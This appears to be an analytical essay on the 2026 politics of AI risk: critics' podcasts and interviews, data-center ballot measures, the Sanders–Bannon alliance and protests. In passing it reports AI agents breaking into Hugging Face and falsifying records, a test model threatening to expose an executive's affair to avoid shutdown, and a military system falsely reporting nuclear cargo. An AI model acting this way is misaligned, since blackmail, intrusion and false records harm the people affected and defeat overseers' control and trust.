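Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, is the left's most prominent believer in extreme risks from AI. In late April he hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation" and told viewers that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". The speakers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher.

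On 4 May, Bender and Hanna played clips of the event on their podcast and mocked nearly all of it (*Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, 2026). Hanna is director of research at Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, called the discussion of superintelligence "nonsense". Bender said she thought people would never build a superintelligence.

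Bender and Hanna came closest to agreeing with the panel, probably without meaning to, when Krueger explained that loss of control was a danger from AI agents rather than chatbots. Bender rephrased this as "synthetic text extruding machines that you hooked up to other software", which cause "random actions" in the world. Hanna added that what matters is what people connect such a system to and how much control they give it. Margaret Mitchell, Bender's co-author on the parrot paper, had used much the same reasoning to argue against fully autonomous agents. Bender and Hanna used it to play down the threat, although a machine that takes random actions through other people's software sounds dangerous.

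"Random" was also a poor description. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer divided up work and falsified records, which took more organization than Bender's phrase suggests.

Tegmark told the audience about an AI that learned it was due to be shut down, found evidence of the chief executive's affair in company e-mails, and threatened to reveal it. Bender said that Anthropic had merely been writing interactive fiction with its model Claude. The correction was important because listeners could easily have thought that the executive was real. But a model generates its next command from the text it receives, so an agent with access to a real inbox containing similar text could send a similar threat. A fictional test can therefore reveal a real risk, though it doesn't show how often such threats would occur.

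Hanna was also quick to dismiss Krueger's claim that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions the previous month. Hanna had better reasons to distrust coding benchmarks. High scores don't always mean good performance on real work, and Bender noted that outsiders can't check whether the test questions were in the training data.

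Most of the podcast's criticism was about responsibility. Maréchal pointed out that people who discuss nuclear weapons don't treat the bombs as decision-makers, and she wanted discussions of AI to focus on those who build, sell and deploy it. Sanders had blamed the companies too, and Bender thought this was how people worried about extinction had won him over. Maréchal called the result an "enemy of my enemy" fallacy. She said effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries and think tanks, which gave people in Washington a reason to overlook their differences.

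### Gebru's answer to the summer's break-ins

Bender and Hanna recorded their podcast before the public knew about the summer's break-ins. Gebru gave several interviews afterwards and stood by the parrot metaphor. On 1 October, two days after technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, she appeared in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said the companies were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The transcript is in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026).

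Gebru gave a fuller account in *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper. Discussing Hugging Face, she said that OpenAI had trained models to exploit vulnerabilities and then tested them without properly isolating them from the internet, so the models did what their training had prepared them to do. She found it absurd to present this as a super-powerful AI running wild when it showed that the company lacked basic security. Her explanation implies that software did serious damage outside the company because nobody had contained it. That is enough to support the mild form of autonomy fear, though Gebru wouldn't use that term.

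The interviewer also asked about an American naval patrol. According to press reports, a military AI system wrongly reported that a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material, and the crew prepared to board it. An officer realized at the last moment that the report was AI-generated and false. Gebru called this a perfect example of a stochastic parrot, because the system produced fluent text without understanding it and people nearly acted on it. She exaggerated when she said that two countries had almost gone to war. But the example shows how she connects the two criticisms. In her view, talk of a "machine god" persuades officers to trust software with decisions it is unfit to make, so the hype makes the software more dangerous.

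This explains why she distrusts some proposals that sound like her own. She favors allowing enough time for thorough testing, but objects to the phrase "slowing AI" because it implies that giant models are the only path. She would prefer small organizations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. She also doubts that METR, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI, is independent, because effective altruists, including an early investor in Anthropic, have funded it. She would rather have experienced cybersecurity specialists do the work. Her concern about funding is reasonable, although OpenAI would not have wanted METR's findings.

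Gebru recalled on Duran's podcast that by November she was telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they asked how she knew, she replied that she wasn't the one who should have to answer that. She also said that she had asked Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and that he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human being, but AI could. She interpreted such warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

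Gebru also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were using the supposed danger as an excuse to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November, two weeks after the podcast came out, so she was wrong about Anthropic. Her request that people who make claims about new abilities publish their data and methods is more reasonable. But she also said that she gives no credence to anything people from these companies say, which would have meant ignoring the OpenAI employees who warned about poor security.

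### Data centers on the ballot

Opposition to data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, has grown without anyone having to settle these disputes. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They favored limiting development in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, they presumably voted no to limit development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposal to require a review of certain developments.

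The voters' reasons were mostly practical. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) listed water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), a Fox Business article, covered electricity costs and local control. Capital B, which covers Black communities, reported anger about utility bills and pollution, and Mahoney credited Black environmental organizers with years of work on the issue (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a community organizer in Texas said rural voters had noticed the same politicians closing schools for lack of money and giving billions to data centers.

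Someone who expects the AI bubble to burst and someone who expects AI to take over could both vote for a ban on data centers. So could a neighbor who uses ChatGPT every day but can't sleep because of the noise of a generator. Rogers (2026), in *The data center fight is going global*, calls data centers "a shared enemy", which describes this alliance well.

The results support Merchant's claim that opponents of the industry were winning, but they can't be credited to the left alone, since local control is a traditional conservative cause. They are also a poor measure of national opinion, because more than two-thirds of the measures were in Ohio (21) and Illinois (seven), and such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. An October poll found broader support in Ohio, where 71% of residents favored a temporary ban on new construction.

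A ban on data centers does little directly about AI agents. A company that can't build in one town may build in another, and existing agents will keep running in existing data centers. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power could slow the training of more capable models, which would please people who fear those models. But the shortage wouldn't make any company isolate its tests properly.

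### From Sanders to Bannon

On 15 September, Sanders and Bannon appeared at the same event in Washington. Both warned that AI could be catastrophic and that its makers had too much power, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) described AI as disrupting the usual political alliances.

Unlike the agreement behind the ballot measures, this one depends on a shared belief that AI may become extremely powerful. A thorough skeptic would have had little reason to join the two men on stage. Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon said that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", and would rather have President Trump use his executive powers. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, described the two men's proposals as far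 apart. The choice between Congress and the president also decides who will control the rules, and their supporters are unlikely to want the same people in charge.

The Future of Life Institute has tried to turn such encounters into a movement. Bracy attended its conference in New Orleans for what the organizers called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" continuum. The participants included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers, and parents of children harmed by AI. Bracy had never met 97% of them, but over two days the participants wrote a joint Pro-Human AI Declaration, which combines opposition to corporate power with a wish to protect families. She came away thinking progressives should help build on it.

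When Tegmark praised this coalition at Sanders's panel, Bender and Hanna responded with screams. Maréchal agreed that it would be bad if a superintelligence wiped people out, but saw no basis for an alliance against something she considered imaginary. She thought the urgent problem was the technology industry's power over the American government, a government that Bannon's side of the coalition had helped bring to office.

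### Marches and walkouts

Labor unions have been easier for skeptics to work with. Maréchal attended Sanders's press conference with leaders of unions representing nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. She thought they "really nailed it" by talking about the loss of decent jobs and of workers' power. A union can make that argument because its members lose the work whether AI does it well or badly.

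But at least one union has also joined people who warn of extinction. National Nurses United was among 18 partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a protest planned for 20 October. Environmental groups such as Food & Water Watch and the Sunrise Movement also joined, along with the consumer group Public Citizen and a group called Stop the AI Race. The campaign's slogan was that people, not tech CEOs, should decide the future of AI. To support it, the organizers quoted someone who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%. Gebru would presumably call that the companies' own marketing, but the nurses and environmentalists backed a campaign that used it.

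PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, drew about 1,000 people to a rally in London on 21 November. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people toward Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, as Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. The marchers called for regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centers. The two protests' demands are compatible, and their separate dates don't prove that the groups had quarreled.

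The open hostility has come mainly from researchers and advocates, and much of it is about money and credit. Bracy complained that AI safety groups are better funded than hers and "seem to save their harshest critiques for us". Maréchal and Gebru objected to effective altruists' wealth and influence as well as their beliefs.

The demand to "freeze AI" suits a mixed coalition because its members can support it without agreeing on when the freeze should end. A nurses' union might agree to end it in return for guarantees about staffing and a human decision in every diagnosis. An environmental group might want clean power and lower water use. People who fear an AI takeover would want proof that companies can control their agents, and could reasonably reject a deal that satisfied everyone else.
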